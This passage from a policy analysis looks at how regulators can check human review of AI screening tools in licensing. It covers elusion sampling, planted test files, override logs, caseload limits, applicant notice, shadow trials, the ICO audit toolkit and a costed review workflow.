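| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 1,500 |

Halving the bound requires reviewing twice as many files. The board also gets the tighter bound only if the larger sample contains no deficient files. With 75 deficient files in the pile, the chance that a sample of 600 includes none of them is less than 1%.

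The board will usually find some deficient files. Two in a sample of 300 suggest about 61 in the whole pile, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 220, which is too wide to show whether the tool has improved since last year. The two files may be more useful than the estimate, because staff can work out why the tool missed them and search the rest of the pile for similar ones.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence when deficient files are rare. In this example, the tool flagged 425 deficient files, so its detection rate would be 82% even if it missed 91. If only 1% of renewals were deficient, it would flag 85 deficient files, and a clean sample of 300, which would take the same 150 hours to read, would still allow about 94 misses. The detection rate could then be as low as 47%.

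This assumes that officials spot every problem in the files they sample. If they spot only 60%, the upper bound for a sample of 300 in which they find no problems rises from 91 files to about 150. People miss more problems when they expect to find none, so the board should mix sampled files with flagged ones and not tell officials which are which.

#### The same check in lawsuits

Lawyers call this an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents, and software searches leave many documents unread, known as the null set. The test checks a random sample of the null set for relevant documents. Favro ruled on one such test in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, as a court-appointed special master in a US patent case. A company had sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant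 ones, a rate of 0.08%.

Even that low rate implies about 490 relevant documents in the whole pile, and because only two were found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800. Favro notes that the parties may agree to stop searching when the rate falls below a benchmark such as 2%, but that a low rate is less reassuring when the pile is large and relevant documents are rare. In this case, one additional search of the null set found 28 more documents, all relevant. Favro then ordered the company to review another 50.

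ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling both the documents that people have reviewed and the null set, which contains those the tool marked as not relevant, because sampling the null set alone can overstate the share of relevant documents found. In licensing, a second official would reread some of the flagged files that the first official approved. In the renewals example, staff recognise only 404 of the 425 deficient files that the tool flags, and no sample of unflagged files would reveal the other 21.

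Legal reviewers miss much more than that. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) cites two studies in which reviewers found on average 59% and 50% of the relevant documents. It also describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had only 20%. Their results looked good because 79% of the documents they had retrieved were relevant, much as a screening tool looks good to staff who see mostly correct flags.

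In a lawsuit, the opposing side sees the result of the test and can press for more searching, as happened in Favro's case. Nobody does this when a licensing board renews an unflagged licence, so an outside auditor would have to.

### Test cases with known answers

Random sampling is a slow way to test officials, because a sample of 300 files contains only two or three with faults they could miss. A regulator can learn faster by adding files with known faults to the queue. If officials catch 27 out of 30, their true catch rate is probably between 73% and 98%. The most useful test files are those the tool doesn't flag, because they test whether officials notice a fault without a prompt.

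The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has used fake applicants to test a real licensing process that did not involve AI. *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes how GAO set up three fictitious companies, rented an empty space for each and applied for licences to hold dangerous radioactive material. In two cases, officials became suspicious when they visited the site, and the company got no licence. In the third, the official accepted the company's assurances without examining key aspects of the business and granted the licence. GAO used it to secure commitments to buy enough material to be attractive for use in a dirty bomb.

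Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the test showed where the process failed, and the NRC responded by training officials to scrutinise applicants during visits. In 2019 it also updated its guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants for such licences. The visits also show a limit of any tool that reads only documents, since nothing in a well-written application would have revealed that the premises were empty.

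Renting premises for a test is expensive, but for a licence decided on paper, an experienced official could probably make a convincing test file in an hour. The board needs a way to withdraw the file before anyone issues a real licence. Test files might also make faults common enough for officials to keep looking for them, though nobody has shown this in licensing. They only measure how well officials catch the faults that somebody thought to plant, so they don't replace the random sample.

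### Logs of overrides

An override is a decision that goes against the tool's output. A regulator that logs overrides will sooner or later find that there are few of them, and the number alone doesn't reveal why. Leaving aside cases where officials wrongly overrule a correct output:

override rate = tool's error rate × share of errors that officials catch

Suppose two offices each override the tool in 2% of cases. In the first, the tool is wrong 2% of the time and officials catch every error. In the second, it is wrong 10% of the time and officials catch a fifth of its errors. Their logs look identical, but the first office lets no errors through and the second lets through 80 per 1,000 files. Test cases can distinguish the two by measuring the share of errors that officials catch. If that share is only 20%, an override rate of 2% implies that the tool is wrong 10% of the time.

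According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to identify reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. It also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

Asking officials for reasons only when they disagree with the AI may backfire, because it makes agreeing easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A fairer log would require a short reason either way, such as the page that settled the matter. At a minute per file, this would take the renewals board about 170 hours a year.

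Even a good log has no disagreement to record when the tool flags nothing and the official notices nothing. A signature is similarly limited, because it proves who approved a step but not what they read. This is also true of the cryptographic signatures that the Regulatory Context Protocol requires at its checkpoints.

### Caseload limits

Officials can't catch an omission in documents they have no time to open. A daily limit on files helps, but it protects short files much better than long ones, so a daily limit on pages would work better.

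The evidence that time matters comes mainly from the patent examiners described earlier, who granted more applications when they had less time for each. It is less certain whether time pressure also makes people rely more on a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the earlier research inconsistent and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Reviewers therefore need enough time to read carefully, but having it doesn't guarantee that they will. Managers will find this safeguard the hardest to accept, because the tool was supposed to save time.

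### Notice and appeal

Applicants know their own files better than any official does, so they can check AI summaries at little expense to the regulator and are motivated to do it. A regulator could send each applicant the summary and allow a week for corrections. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that the UK Home Office doesn't tell asylum applicants about the AI or let them see or correct its summaries of their interviews, although the summary tool has been in full use since April 2026.

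Canada's written requirements go further. Under those listed in its 2023 assessment, IRCC must explain a refusal in plain language, including the system's role and output. But the department says it can't disclose the spreadsheets that show officers the sorting result. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer quoted by New Canadian Media, says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the tool classified them. They can ask IRCC to reconsider a refusal or go to court, but by then the classification may already have affected the decision.

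Notifying applicants helps catch only the errors that hurt their case. An applicant will report a missing reference but not a missing conviction, and the taxi driver whose summary omits the clinic's letter has no reason to point out the omission.

### A trial alongside ordinary review

Before launch, a regulator can run the tool on live applications while officials decide them as usual, without seeing its output. A senior official then examines the applications on which the tool and the officials disagree to find out how often the tool misses problems.

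A useful trial is larger than most regulators would expect. To measure a detection rate of about 85% to within 5 percentage points, the board needs this many deficient files:

1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

If 5% of applications are deficient, the trial would need to cover about 3,900 applications. The DBS tested its summary tool on about 140 real cases, which at that rate would include seven deficient ones. If officials catch 90% of deficient files independently of the tool, they and the tool would disagree on around 230 applications, which would require about 115 hours of extra reading. The larger drawback is delay, because the tool saves no time while the trial runs.

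This kind of trial can't detect problems that both the official and the tool miss, and it measures the tool alone rather than an official using it. To address the second limitation, a regulator should use comparison groups like those in the Home Office's pilots. It should also repeat the trial whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

### The Information Commissioner's toolkit

ICO's *Human review*, part of the Commissioner's audit toolkit, collects many of these controls in one list. It divides them into ways to meet the ICO's expectations and options to consider. Some would change how an office handles a file, while others mostly tell staff to do a good job:

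| Control | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan with sample size, target accuracy and tolerance | Expected | Changes the process if a bad result stops the tool |
| Manageable caseload | Expected | Changes the process once somebody sets a number |
| Process for reviewing and overturning a reviewer's decisions | Expected | Changes the process |
| Log of overrides with reasons | Expected | Creates a record, but may discourage overrides |
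| Training and suitable qualifications | Expected | Instructs staff |
| Checklists and standard procedures | Optional | Mostly instructs staff |
| Return to manual review if accuracy drops | Optional | Changes the process |
| "Mystery shopping" with misleading information | Optional | Tests what reviewers actually do |

Mystery shopping and the return to manual review, the two controls that would do most to expose or contain inattentive review, are both optional. An organisation could meet the expectations with a training course, a log that it doesn't analyse and a caseload that it considers manageable. The list includes a sampling method, but doesn't specify that the sample should include cases in which the AI found nothing, or mention the order in which reviewers see the evidence and the AI's output. Still, a regulator that put numbers in the test plan and adopted the optional items would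 have much stronger protection against over-reliance than the DBS's published safeguards provide.

### A combined workflow

Suppose the board with 10,000 renewals has staff who read every file for half an hour, or 5,000 hours a year. It has completed a trial and now wants to save time without handing decisions to the tool. It tells applicants about the tool and lets them correct what it has extracted. Officials read flagged and high-consequence files in full before they see a summary, and they refuse nobody without a full reading. They read a random 300 of the other unflagged files in full, and spend ten minutes on the key documents in each of the rest. The test cases go among those short readings. The times below are assumptions:

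| Step | Files | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged files, documents before summary | 900 | 36 | 540 |
| Unflagged high-consequence files, read the same way | 455 | 36 | 273 |
| Random sample, read in full without a summary | 300 | 30 | 150 |
| All other unflagged files, short reading | 8,345 | 10 | 1,391 |
| Test cases, including an hour to prepare each | 100 | 70 | 117 |
| Short reason recorded for every decision | 10,000 | 1 | 167 |
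| Corrections from applicants | 200 | 15 | 50 |

The total is about 2,690 hours, which cuts reading time by 46%. If each case also involves half an hour of other work, as in the earlier example, the board saves 23% of its staff time and can decide about 30% more cases. A board that now audits only 10% of renewals would save nothing, because its audit takes only 500 hours. It could read only the flagged files and the random sample in about 690 hours, but it would have to accept that the other renewals were automated.

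The number of deficient files the full workflow catches depends mostly on how much officials notice in the ten-minute readings. If they notice half of the problems in those files, they find about 444 of the 500 deficient renewals, almost as many as the 450 they found by reading everything. If they notice a fifth, they find about 423. The board could use the 100 test cases to find out which rate is closer. The test cases would also be the quickest way to detect that workload had cut the readings from ten minutes to two, because the board's other figures would show only another 1,100 hours saved.
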